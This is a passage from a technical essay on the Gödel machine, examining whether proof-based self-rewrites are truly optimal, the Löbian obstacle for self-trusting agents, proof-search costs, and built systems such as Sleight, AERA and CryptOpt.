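Step 3 of the proof relies on consistency, which is enough when the axioms give the right probability for everything that can happen and the machine's life has a known end. Both utilities can then be derived from the axioms by a finite calculation. If the machine proved the wrong comparison, the axioms would imply both that comparison and its negation, so they would be inconsistent.

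This argument fails if the axioms are wrong about the world. The lever learner whose axioms swap the two levers' probabilities proves that it should pull the worse lever more often. This rewrite is globally optimal under Theorem 4.1 as stated, although it reduces the learner's reward by about 200 over 5,000 steps.

The theorem needs soundness instead, at least for target theorems. If the axioms are sound, the theorem follows almost immediately, because everything the machine proves is true, including the target theorem. But soundness is much harder to check. Designers may have good grounds for their axioms about arithmetic and the hardware, but their axioms about the environment are assumptions, and a conclusion proved from them is no more certain than they are. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* draws the same conclusion about all agents that act on proofs. It argues that these agents have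 to assume prior probabilities for their environments, and because the priors are arbitrary, a proof about the environment is no more reliable than a statistical calculation.

Even with true axioms, a rewrite can turn out badly, because the usual utility function is an expected value. Suppose the present solver is certain to earn 5 over the rest of the machine's life, while a proposed rewrite has a 10% chance of earning 100 and a 90% chance of earning nothing. The machine makes the rewrite because its expected reward is 10, although it will probably earn nothing. It has only one life, so it can't rely on luck evening out over many attempts.

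Designers who dislike such gambles can use worst-case reward as the utility function. The machine would then reject this rewrite, but it might reject nearly all others too. In the worst case neither lever ever yields any reward, so every way of pulling levers has a utility of zero and switching never raises the lever learner's utility.

### Improvements that no proof reaches

Three results from logic and computer science suggest that a proof-based machine must miss good rewrites. One is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which means that some useful rewrites may have no proof. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much with these either. He is right that humans can't prove such rewrites useful, but an engineer can test a change without a proof and keep it if the results are good.

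Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs 1. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether the property holds. *The Self-Improvement Problem* applies this theorem to self-improving agents and proves that no test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

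Suppose the goal is to output 1 and the present program outputs 0. The proof constructs a candidate program that runs the test on itself, then outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it. The test is wrong in both cases, because it either accepts a candidate that improves nothing or rejects one that achieves the goal. A random test that errs at most a third of the time can't exist either, since a program could simulate every possible sequence of its coin tosses and turn it into a test that never errs.

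The Gödel machine avoids this contradiction because it isn't designed to accept every improvement. It also loses nothing by rejecting this particular candidate. The target theorem compares a future in which the machine runs the candidate with one in which it doesn't, and the machine runs only what it has accepted, so a program that does well only when rejected can't help it. The machine does lose out when an ordinary improvement has no proof.

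Schmidhuber gives two replies to the objection that Rice's theorem leaves only trivial improvements provable. First, many published theorems about learning methods are trivial in Rice's sense, though scientists don't consider them trivial. Second, Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life encounters a finite number of events. For example, whether a program outputs 1 within a million cycles is decidable, because one can run it for a million cycles and check.

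*The Self-Improvement Problem* partly supports this reply. If running time and the number of candidates are both limited, testing every candidate finds an improvement in the score within the time limit whenever one exists. But that score can rise with every accepted update while the true score falls. A Gödel machine with a known last cycle avoids this problem because its utility function covers exactly the cycles it has left. However, simulating every candidate to the end of the machine's life takes longer than the life itself, so the machine needs a shortcut, and there is no guarantee that one exists.

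Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967 shows that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is far faster on all but finitely many inputs. This doesn't contradict Theorem 4.1, which guarantees only a program that is better than waiting, not the best possible one. The finitely many exceptions may also include every input the machine ever receives. Schmidhuber's own answer is that the machine ignores any speed-up whose usefulness it can't prove and can still use the others.

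He deals similarly with the objection that the world may not be computable. Physicists describe the world with real numbers, most of which no program can compute, yet their theories are finite strings of symbols. A proof about such a world may still show which of two strategies is better.

### Rewrites that are no worse

Relaxing the target theorem from $>$ to $\geq$ weakens the optimality theorem, which guarantees only that running the current switchprog is at least as good as waiting for another one. The machine can then also make rewrites that merely cause delay.

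Suppose the machine gets a reward of 1 for pressing a button once, at any time in the next 10,000 cycles. A rewrite that delays the press by one cycle is no worse than pressing now, provided the machine still presses later. The relaxed rule permits this delay and then the next one. A known deadline prevents harm, because another delay at the last possible cycle would forfeit the reward. Without a deadline, the reward depends on whether the machine correctly predicts that it will press the button later.

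### One proof for all later rewrites

The first rewrite may replace the proof searcher itself, so something must prevent later rewrites from being destructive. Schmidhuber argues that the first proof does this, because the machine must prove that a rewrite is useful when all its consequences are taken into account, including all further rewrites. He concludes that such a learner needs no separate level for learning to learn, or another above that, because all the levels "are automatically collapsed into one".

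In the target theorem, the utility of switching includes all reward until the end of the machine's life, whatever later rewrites do. Because it counts only the total, a proof of the theorem doesn't establish that each later rewrite is good. If switching brings an extra 1,000 in reward and leads to a later rewrite that loses 300, the net gain is 700 and the switch can still pass.

Schmidhuber's answer also leaves open how the machine could find such a proof. Suppose switchprog installs a better searcher, which will then make its own rewrites. The machine must first prove that those rewrites will do more good than harm. It could work out in advance what the new searcher will find, but then it would already have done the new searcher's work. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares treat this as a general problem for self-improving agents, which need to reason reliably about future versions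 of themselves that are far more intelligent.

In general, the machine can't use the natural solution, a general argument that the new searcher's rewrites will be useful. The argument is that the searcher will make only rewrites it has proved useful, and what it proves is true. People who believe the axioms can argue this way.

### Löb's theorem

Write $T$ for the machine's axioms and inference rules, and $\Box\varphi$ for the statement "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The argument about the new searcher needs the step

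$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi,$$

which means that if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system with ordinary arithmetic can prove this only for statements $\varphi$ that it can prove anyway.

To see why, suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. A trick like the one that lets a program contain its own description yields a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$". The rest takes five steps:

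1. If $T$ proves $L$, then $T$ also proves that it proves $L$, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together these give $\varphi$. $T$ can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
2. Combining this with $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, $T$ proves $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$.
3. This is just what $L$ states, so $T$ proves $L$.
4. $T$ can check that proof, so it proves $\Box L$.
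5. From steps 2 and 4, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

Let $\varphi$ be "rewrite W is useful". If the machine could prove "whenever I prove W useful, W is useful", it could prove that W is useful, even if W is harmful. A machine that could prove this conditional for every rewrite would accept every rewrite. If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A system of this kind that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1, so no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

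*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes the missing step as a form of trust. One proof system trusts another about a statement if the first can prove that the statement is true whenever the second proves it. By Löb's theorem, a system can trust itself only about statements it can already prove.

### What the obstacle does to a self-improving machine

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) considers agents that build successors and must first prove that building each one achieves a fixed goal. It calls the difficulty of proving this the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) extends the problem to agents that maximize expected utility and then to the Gödel machine.

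Their agent has a default action for every situation. A part of the agent called the suggester may propose a different action, along with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and follows the suggestion only if it is valid. Anyone who believes the axioms can see that this agent does at least as well as its default.

One possible action is to replace the agent with a new version of the same design, perhaps with a better suggester. To justify this, the agent has to prove that the new version's default is at least as good as the agent's own, which may be easy, and that the new version does at least as well as its own default. An outside observer would accept the second claim for the same reason as before, but the agent can't use that reason if the new version works with the same axioms. In that case, the agent can't justify even an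 obviously safe replacement.

Adding the missing trust as an extra axiom makes the system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with a case they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that it will get pressed later. Trusting such a proof, the agent concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. Each later version reasons in the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. An agent that can't trust its successor's proofs presses the button at once. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle therefore has to avoid reintroducing this paradox.

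Fallenstein and Soares find a further problem with the Gödel machine's strict target theorem. To prove that switching is better than not switching, the machine must show that it would do worse if it didn't switch. But the unmodified machine will run any program it can prove useful from its axioms. If those axioms were inconsistent, it might "prove" any program useful, and by luck it might run the best one. The machine can't rule this out, because it can't prove that its axioms are consistent. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it can't prove any action strictly better than carrying on as before.

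That conclusion is too broad. In the earlier lever-pressing example, the switch reached the highest possible reward per cycle before any other rewrite could take effect. Even a lucky accident could not have let the unmodified machine catch up, so the proof needed no assumption of consistency. The objection applies when the unmodified machine still has time and room to do better than the proposed rewrite, which is probably the more common case.

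The same problem can keep a useless searcher running. To delete it, the machine would have to prove that the searcher won't find anything worth the computing time it uses. If the search had no time limit, a proof that it will never prove some particular statement would also prove that the axioms are consistent, because every statement follows from inconsistent axioms.

None of this contradicts Theorem 4.1, which covers only rewrites that the machine has proved useful. But it does make it more likely that the machine will prove no rewrite useful, in which case the theorem applies to nothing. The problem is most serious for rewrites that create a better searcher, which were supposed to let self-improvement build on itself.

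### Partial solutions

One way around this is for each version of the agent to approve only successors that use a weaker proof system. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ extend $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$. After seven such rewrites, the agent reaches $T_0$ and can't justify another in this way. Fallenstein and Soares, who take this idea from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, don't find it satisfying.

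They prefer an infinite sequence of sound systems that Fallenstein constructed in 2013. Each system trusts the next, so the agent never runs out of systems. The trust covers only statements that something holds at every time step, and a program must be able to check the statement for any single step. If the environment is computable, one such statement is "The AI has not destroyed the world by step $\ell$", for all $\ell$.

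Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of two endless streams of reward can be stated as a claim whose every case is a finite calculation, provided later rewards count for less. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of successive steps are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. After the first four steps, all later rewards can add at most 1/8. "The new plan is at least as good as the default" then means that for any two cut-off points, the new plan's reward up to the first, plus the most it could still earn, is at least the default's reward up to the second. Each pair of cut-off points gives one finite calculation. This lets their agent justify an unlimited series of rewrites, but they found no way to transfer the result to the Gödel machine, which requires the new plan to be strictly better than the default.

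Other researchers change the agent's logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes a weaker logic for agents that never believe contradictions but don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem can't be derived in it. This logic doesn't directly help a Gödel machine, because the machine's theorems come from a system with arithmetic, where Löb's theorem holds. To benefit, the machine would have to act on some kind of belief weaker than proof.

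*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers estimators that revise their estimates when given new arguments. If such an estimator learns that a good argument for a large value of X exists, it could raise its estimate of X without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this, and the paper describes it as plausible, but doesn't prove, that an estimator could trust itself in this sense. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, designed to get around the Löbian obstacle with probabilities, runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

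A property "tiles" if an agent that has it will build only successors that have it too. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that one usually can't show this for a single desirable property alone, because every other property used in the argument has to carry over as well. *Tiling Without Omniscience* finds that a 2025 theorem by Demski and two co-authors assumes exact knowledge of which action the agent's later self will consider best. If that knowledge is slightly off, the guarantee weakens by the same amount, so the agent might still gain a little by changing itself.

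Earlier work on agents that reason about themselves used reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that let a computation look up the result of any computation, including its own. *Seeking Collaborators* objects that such devices don't appear feasible in our universe and that they avoid the hard question. An agent can easily trust a successor if it can foresee everything the successor will do, but a self-improving agent needs a reason to trust one it can't predict.

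### Which rewrites escape

The obstacle concerns proofs about what later proofs will achieve, so it doesn't affect a rewrite that leaves the machine running a simple, fixed program. In the lever-pressing example, switchprog could delete the proof searcher, and the machine could calculate the result from the hardware and reward axioms.

Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof concerns a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Much of this proof doesn't depend on whether the searcher's theorems are true. The machine can show from the hardware axioms that the new subroutine gives the same results in half the time.

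Proving that a faster searcher will earn more reward is harder than proving that it is faster. If the speed-up lets the searcher find a rewrite at cycle 1,000,000 instead of 2,000,000, and that rewrite adds 0.1 reward per cycle, the speed-up adds 100,000 reward. But if the axioms are wrong and the rewrite reduces reward by 0.1 per cycle, the speed-up loses 100,000. People who trust the axioms will expect the gain, but the machine can't rule out the loss by proving that everything it proves is true. It would need another argument, such as a limit on the harm later rewrites can do. A faster solver is a better candidate than a faster searcher because it earns extra reward directly, though the proof must still show that the change won't lead the searcher to worse rewrites later.

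*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. The new version may think but not act, so the problem becomes the easier one of whether to trust its individual conclusions. In a Gödel machine, this could mean leaving the axioms and the *check()* instruction fixed and letting rewrites change only the order in which the searcher tries proof techniques. The machine would then still run only what the original check accepts, however strange the new searcher was.

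The drawback of a fixed checker is that some of the machine's code stays as its designers wrote it. Schmidhuber counts the absence of any fixed code among the Gödel machine's main advantages, and he says that the optimality theorem (Theorem 4.1) depends on it. But the proof doesn't use this property, so the theorem would also hold for a machine with a fixed checker, although that machine would have fewer rewrites to choose from.

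A limited life also makes the obstacle a matter of computing time rather than impossibility, as it does with Rice's theorem. Before its life ends, the successor can write only proofs up to a certain length, so for any one statement, the machine could check every string up to that length. If it finds a proof, it can prove the statement itself. If it doesn't, it has shown that the successor will never find one. But even for proofs of up to 100 bits, this means checking more than $10^{30}$ strings.

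### Carrying the guarantee over to another design

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, claim to transfer the optimality theorem to a different kind of self-improving program. Their program contains a description of itself, which it uses to simulate its own run for a limited number of steps. It then evaluates the result and edits its code accordingly. It can use almost any method to evaluate and edit, such as a genetic algorithm or reinforcement learning, but with such methods the design does not guarantee improvement.

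To obtain the guarantee, Zhang and colleagues replace both the evaluator and the editor. The new evaluator accepts a rewrite only if the simulated run contains a valid proof of a target theorem that is still in time. The new editor searches for such proofs as a Gödel machine does. They argue that the resulting program and the Gödel machine make the same rewrites in the same order, and that every rewrite is therefore globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense.

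The guarantee thus comes from the parts taken from the Gödel machine. The result shows that one can build a Gödel machine in this form, but it doesn't extend to versions of the program that evaluate changes in any other way. The proof also has the same weak step as Schmidhuber's, since it relies on consistency to make the proved comparison true. The learner with the swapped lever probabilities would be a counterexample here too.

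Timing is another problem, because the definition of equivalence compares the order of the rewrites and the behaviour between them, but not how long the two machines take. Suppose the simulation needs ten real cycles for each simulated one, and the machine lives for 10 million real cycles. The current program earns 1 per cycle, while a proposed rewrite would earn nothing for 2 million cycles and then 2 per cycle. Over 10 million cycles, the rewrite would earn 16 million instead of 10 million. But the simulated program gets only 1 million cycles, so with the rewrite it would earn nothing instead of 1 million. Axioms that described the slower machine correctly would prevent it from choosing this rewrite, but then the two machines could no longer prove the same rewrites useful.

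The theorem also states that each new program in a "viable" series of rewrites keeps the ability to simulate itself. This is largely true by definition, because Zhang and colleagues call a series viable only if every program in it, except possibly the last, has the self-simulating form. The machine could still prove that it should delete its searcher, which would end the series.

Zhang and colleagues present limited self-simulation as a way for a program to examine itself without the full self-proof that Löb's theorem rules out. The version with the guarantee loses this advantage because it accepts only rewrites justified by a proof from its axioms. It therefore faces the same Löbian obstacle as the Gödel machine whenever a rewrite leaves a proof searcher in place.

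## How the proofs are searched for, and what has been built

A Gödel machine does not modify itself until its searcher has proved the target theorem, so whether it ever improves depends on the speed of the search. Schmidhuber specifies an initial searcher, bias-optimal proof search (BIOPS), which applies Levin search to proof techniques, the small programs that write proofs.

### Bias-optimal proof search

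BIOPS starts with a prior probability $P(w)$ for every proof technique $w$. It then works in phases numbered $i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ In phase $i$, it takes each technique with $P(w) \geq 2^{-i}$ and does two things:

1. It runs the technique until the technique halts, causes an error or has used $2^i P(w)$ steps.
2. It undoes whatever the technique wrote in the scratch area.

A technique with probability 1/8 first runs in phase 3, for one step, then gets two steps in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10. No complete technique is the beginning of another, so their probabilities sum to at most 1, and the runs in phase $i$ together take at most $2^i$ steps. Only a successful call to *check()* interrupts the search.

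The "bias" in the name is the prior $P$. Schmidhuber calls a searcher $n$-bias-optimal if, within any total time $T_{total}$, it is sure to find every solution that has probability $P$ and needs at most $P \cdot T_{total}/n$ steps. Given a billion steps and a solution with probability 1/1,000, a searcher with $n = 1$ is sure to succeed if the solution takes up to a million steps. With $n = 8$, the limit is 125,000. A bias-optimal searcher thus wastes little time given its prior, but the search is still slow if the prior gives the solution a low probability.

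Unlike programs in ordinary Levin search, proof techniques can read the clock and the latest inputs, so the same technique may write a different proof each time BIOPS restarts it. A technique that always specifies the same switching cycle may get enough steps only after that cycle has passed, so it has to read the clock and pick a later one.

### What the constant hides

Theorem 5.1 of Schmidhuber's report concerns a series of proof tasks whose difficulty is measured by an integer $k$. If some fast technique $w$, unknown to the designers, needs at most $f(k)$ steps to produce a proof of difficulty $k$, no matter when it starts, then BIOPS needs at most a constant times $f(k)$ steps, written $O(f(k))$. The theorem's proof shows that this constant is proportional to $1/P(w)$.

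As in ordinary Levin search, the constant does not depend on the size of the task but can be enormous. Suppose $w$ consists of 20 instructions, each chosen from 32 equally likely ones. Its probability is $32^{-20} = 2^{-100}$, so the search can take about $10^{30}$ times as long as running $w$ alone.

The table shows the effect for techniques that need 1,000 steps to write their proof, on a computer that executes a billion steps per second. Each technique would finish in a microsecond if it ran alone.

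| Instructions in the technique | $1/P(w)$ | Upper limit on search time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $10^9$ | 37 minutes |
| 8 | $10^{12}$ | 26 days |
| 10 | $10^{15}$ | 73 years |
| 20 | $10^{30}$ | $8 \times 10^{16}$ years |

An actual search may finish earlier, since many techniques stop almost immediately with an error. But a limit of $8 \times 10^{16}$ years, about six million times the age of the universe, satisfies Theorem 5.1.

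The theorem is also trivial for any single proof. If $k$ has only one value, any search that eventually succeeds takes a fixed number of steps, and a large enough constant covers that number. A Gödel machine starts in this position, because it needs a first proof before it can change anything.

BIOPS has an advantage over the searcher in HSEARCH, Marcus Hutter's general problem-solving algorithm, which goes through all proofs in order of length. The time BIOPS needs grows exponentially with the length of the program that writes the proof, rather than with the length of the proof itself. If a loop of eight instructions can write a proof of 10,000 lines, BIOPS could find that proof, while a search through all proofs up to that length would have no chance.

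### Speeding up the searcher

In response to the problem of the constant, Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine, unlike HSEARCH, can rewrite its own searcher. He writes that the limits of $O()$-optimality need no longer matter once the machine has found a useful rewrite, after some initial fraction of its life.

That initial fraction is the difficulty, because the machine can't use the faster searcher until the old one has found the proof required to install it. If this proof needs a technique of 20 instructions, the machine's lifetime will end long before the old searcher finds it.

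Suppose that, by luck, eight instructions are enough. After at most 26 days, the machine installs a new searcher that runs a million times faster. Each additional instruction multiplies the search time by 32, and $32^4$ is about a million, so in another 26 days the new searcher is guaranteed to cover techniques of up to only 12 instructions instead of eight.

Better probabilities help far more than faster execution. A rewrite that raised the probability of the right 20-instruction technique from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-40}$ would shorten the search by a factor of about $10^{18}$. However, the machine would first have to prove that the new distribution leads to more reward, and the Löbian obstacle makes this kind of rewrite hard to justify.

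If the first rewrite leaves the searcher in place, BIOPS can also reuse the successful proof technique, much as Schmidhuber's method for sequences of tasks reuses earlier solutions. BIOPS then spends half its time on techniques that start with the successful one, so a second proof that would otherwise take 20 instructions might need only six. This reuse, too, helps only after the first success.

Before the machine starts, its designers can add theorems to the axioms so that the searcher need not prove them from scratch. Schmidhuber ends his report by asking which generally useful theorems they should add. In the example above, a theorem that saves two instructions shortens the search about a thousandfold.

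They can also replace BIOPS altogether. Theorem 4.1, the global optimality theorem, holds for any initial searcher, as long as the check of the finished proof is reliable.

### The 2011 design

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, described an attempt to build the machine. They knew of no earlier full implementation, and they found three places where the original specification was hard to turn into code. The utility function adds up rewards over future time steps without representing what the machine will be doing then. The target theorem leaves out how the switchbit is connected to switchprog. It is also unclear how the machine's state encodes the environment, its probabilities, the lifetime and the rewards.

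Their solution uses continuations, a concept from programming languages. A continuation is an explicit description of what a program will do next, such as "run A, then run B, and depending on the result run C or D". The machine expands this description only as far as it needs to, since there is no point in working out the details of both C and D before the result of B is known.

The utility function then measures the expected future reward of running a given continuation from a given state. The new target theorem is

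$$u_{\bar s}\big(s, \{\text{wait until } t;\ \textit{switchprog}\}\big) > u_{\bar s}\big(s, \{\textit{scheduler}\}\big).$$

Here $s$ is an expected state of the machine before time $t$. The left side is the value of waiting until $t$ and running switchprog, and the right side is the value of letting the scheduler continue as before. The theorem no longer uses the switchbit and now refers explicitly to the program it is about.

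The small $\bar s$ refers to the state of the machine doing the evaluation, so its present reward and utility functions apply even if switchprog would install different ones. But the model of the environment comes from the future state $s$, because the machine may have learned more by then.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe two ways to search for a proof. The machine can work from the bottom up, as BIOPS does, deriving theorems from the axioms until one of them is a target theorem. Or it can start from a candidate, such as an optimization that compilers already use. It then copies its own state and runs both continuations on the copy until it can show which is better or the switching time has passed. The two methods can also be combined, which explains the "family" in the paper's title.

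Starting from a candidate avoids much of the blind search, but the comparison may still be too slow. If a rewrite's benefit appears only after a billion steps, running both continuations far enough to see it takes two billion. The machine needs a mathematical shortcut, and the paper provides none for the general case.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber claim that adding a proof searcher to an existing solver is always harmless. If the searcher takes half the computing time, they argue, a computer twice as fast makes up for the loss. But the faster computer would also have doubled the speed of the solver on its own, so the search still halves the solver's speed. They do warn that a badly chosen utility function will lead the machine towards a poor program.

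### What ran and what was missing

The part that ran was a platform for the machine, which in 2011 consisted of a virtual machine (a program that acts as a computer for other programs) and a new programming language. The two researchers discussed the difficulties of building programs that inspect themselves in a 2012 book chapter, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*.

In the 2013 interview with MIRI, Steunebrink calls the platform Sleight. It translates programs from the language Scheme and lets them read and change their own code, their variables and the list of procedures they are currently executing. A program can break itself this way, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

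Sleight also lets a program choose when to inspect itself. Steunebrink contrasts this with a machine that may adjust itself freely, but only at two o'clock each night. Sleight divides all work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, which gives about 50 million opportunities per second on an ordinary desktop computer. Steunebrink considered this technical problem solved.

The reasoning part had not yet been built. Steunebrink was working on describing Sleight's rules of operation inside a program that Sleight could run, because a Gödel machine needs this description as its hardware axioms. He also thought Löb's theorem might pose obstacles, and he did not yet know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that includes the prover. Neither the 2011 paper nor the interview reports any rewrite that followed from a proof.

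By then Steunebrink doubted that one could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for the results. He said that, as a hedge, he was also working on AERA, a system that grows from a small initial program through experience. He expected such systems to need teaching, tests and corrections, much as children do.

### The turn to experience

Three years later, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, argued that proof should no longer be the only basis for self-modification, mainly because no general agent in a complex environment can have a full set of axioms about itself and its surroundings. They still see a use for formally verifying individual parts.

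They also point out that a machine might prove its rewrites correct and still perfectly optimize a utility function that was wrong from the start. They object that research on proofs usually begins with a finished candidate, although the more important question is where good candidates come from.

Their alternative is a class of systems they call experience-based AI, with AERA as the existing example. Its knowledge consists of many small pieces called granules, which predict what will happen or suggest how to reach a goal. The system adds granules when something unexpected happens. A new granule has low confidence and at first may only make predictions. The system gives it more influence over actions if those predictions turn out well, and eventually deletes it if they don't.

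Suppose a robot drops a cup after gripping it by the rim and adds a granule that predicts the same result next time. At first, the granule doesn't affect how the robot grips things. After several correct predictions, the robot may use it to choose the handle instead. Nobody has proved that this change is useful, but a wrong granule would probably have made a wrong prediction before it could do damage.

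Like the success-story algorithm (SSA), the system makes changes first and gathers evidence about them later. But it rates each granule mainly by how accurate the granule's predictions are, whereas SSA evaluates a block of changes by all the reward that follows. The system's rating is quicker and more specific, but an accurate prediction can still lead to a harmful action. For this reason, the system can't modify the controller that turns knowledge and goals into actions, and human teachers test the system regularly and can correct its requirements.

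The argument for safety also assumes that the world has regularities to learn from and is not too deceptive or hostile, especially early on. This assumption is much weaker than a full set of axioms, but no proof supports it. Steunebrink gives another reason for the change of direction in an article by Davey (2016), *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?*. Designers can't fully describe the environment, and they also can't foresee which environments an agent will end up in, so a proof made for a controlled setting may stop applying.

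### What machine provers have changed

In his list of frequently asked questions, Schmidhuber considers the objection that automated theorem proving is very hard and that programs of the time needed human help at every crucial point. He answers that important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, increasingly depended on computers. This is not a strong example, because people designed that proof and used the computer to work through its many cases.

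The objection is now much weaker. Modern provers combine a neural network with a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. The network suggests proof steps, and a small, fixed part of Lean checks them and rejects every invalid one, so nobody has to trust the network. A Gödel machine divides the work in the same way.

In 2025, a system called Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, produced formally checked solutions to five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In January 2026, Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 together produced a Lean proof for a research question on a public list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

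In BIOPS terms, a trained network supplies a much better prior. Suppose it gives each of the 20 correct instructions a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/32. The whole technique then has a probability of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. By the same calculation as in the table, the search takes at most about two seconds instead of $8 \times 10^{16}$ years. The real time would be longer, because a large network takes far longer than one step to make a suggestion, but the factor of $10^{30}$ would no longer apply.

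Such a prover could serve as a Gödel machine's initial searcher, but it would make the target theorem harder to prove in one respect. The theorem compares a rewrite with everything the unmodified machine might find later, so the proof may have to bound what a network with billions of parameters could discover. With a simple searcher, the search is slow enough to provide that bound.

### A proof needs true axioms

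The mathematical problems above need only the standard axioms of mathematics and a correct statement of the question. A Gödel machine also needs true axioms about its hardware, rewards and environment, which provers do not supply. If these axioms are false or contradictory, a better prover may only find a harmful rewrite sooner.

Measurements can't fully replace these axioms. Suppose the lever learner pulls the right lever 1,000 times and gets 500 rewards. Standard statistics gives a range of roughly 0.47 to 0.53 for the lever's reward probability, but only by assuming that the pulls are independent and the probability stays the same. If the lever's owner lowers the probability tomorrow, that assumption is false, and proof search could not have revealed this.

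Even in pure mathematics, a formal statement may not capture the intended question. In late 2025, Aristotle proved the formal version of another Erdős problem, number 124. Mathematicians then noticed that this version omitted a condition found in one of Erdős's papers, and that the omission made the problem much easier. The proof was valid, but it left the harder question open. A similar mistake in a self-modifying machine's utility function or environment axioms could justify a rewrite that nobody wanted.

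### Where proof before change works

The approach is practical when people can write down everything a program must do and describe exactly the setting it runs in. Optimizing small, heavily used routines often meets both conditions.

CryptOpt, a system presented in 2023, does this for cryptography. Secure internet connections depend on arithmetic with large numbers, such as multiplication modulo $2^{255}-19$. The specification is complete because it fixes the correct result for every input. CryptOpt makes random changes to the machine code, measures the speed of each version on the actual processor and keeps the faster ones. An equivalence checker then has to prove that the final code computes exactly the specified function. Its developers had verified the checker itself with the proof assistant Coq.

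On recent Intel processors, the method produced what was then the fastest known code for the arithmetic behind two widely used cryptographic standards, one of which Bitcoin uses. The proof covers all inputs, provided that the model of the processor's instructions is right, whereas a test on a million inputs might miss an error that occurs once in $10^{20}$ cases and that an attacker could exploit.

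CryptOpt proves only that the new code is correct. It measures whether the code is faster, because how fast code runs on a modern processor depends on details that are hard to describe in axioms. A Gödel machine would also have to prove that the code is faster and that the gain is worth more than continuing to search.

The specification must also be complete. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it and is very fast. Sorting needs only one more requirement, that the output contain the same items as the input. Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for an agent that answers email or runs a household. Such an agent could safely use proofs to speed up its sorting or arithmetic, but it would need some other way to judge changes to the code that decides what to do.

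## The same changes judged by both rules

The success-story algorithm (SSA) compares reward before a change with reward after it. The Gödel machine compares future reward with the change to future reward without it. Suppose a learner collected 0.10 rewards per step before a change and 0.08 after it, but would have collected only 0.07 if it hadn't changed. SSA undoes the change, because 0.08 is less than 0.10. A Gödel machine that could prove these numbers in advance would make the change, because 0.08 is more than 0.07.

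A learner either makes a change or doesn't, so it can't measure how much more reward one choice brings than the other. SSA uses the reward rate before the change as an estimate of the rate without it, which works if the old rate would have continued. The Gödel machine derives the comparison from its axioms, which works if they are true and strong enough to prove which choice is better. These conditions hold in different situations, so the two rules often disagree about the same change.

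### A small gain in an environment without axioms

Suppose a change raises the chance of a reward at each step from 0.10 to 0.11, and nobody knows enough about the environment to write axioms for it. Over 10,000 steps, the change adds about 100 rewards.

At first, random variation in reward is large compared with the gain. If SSA compares 100 steps before the change with 100 steps after it, it keeps the change about 55 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a useless change. With 1,900 steps on each side, the expected difference is 19 rewards, with a standard deviation of about 19, and SSA keeps the good change about 84 percent of the time. With 7,600 steps on each side, it does so about 98 percent of the time. These figures assume that SSA hasn't already undone the change at an earlier test.

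The Gödel machine never makes this change, because none of its axioms connects the new behaviour with reward. It could turn a record of past rewards into theorems about the past, but to conclude anything about the next step, it would need an axiom such as "the reward probabilities stay the same". The relaxed target theorem doesn't help either, since the machine can't prove that the change does no harm.

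A designer might therefore let a machine act on proofs about recorded data instead. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that make a change whenever they can prove that it immediately raises their utility, which may depend on a finite set of examples. In one illustration, an agent uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two groups, and it may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this raises its utility. With ten recorded points, a polynomial of degree 9 can reproduce any labels. If the labels came from coin tosses, the agent could still correctly prove that this polynomial gets a perfect score on the record, but its predictions for new points would be no better than guesses.

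Wang and colleagues show that such an agent keeps the standard guarantee for learning from examples only if the models it can reach have a fixed limit on their complexity. They propose accepting a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps complexity under a cap that depends on the amount of data. Their results assume that examples come independently from an unchanging source, which a learner with one life can't count on.

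### A faster subroutine

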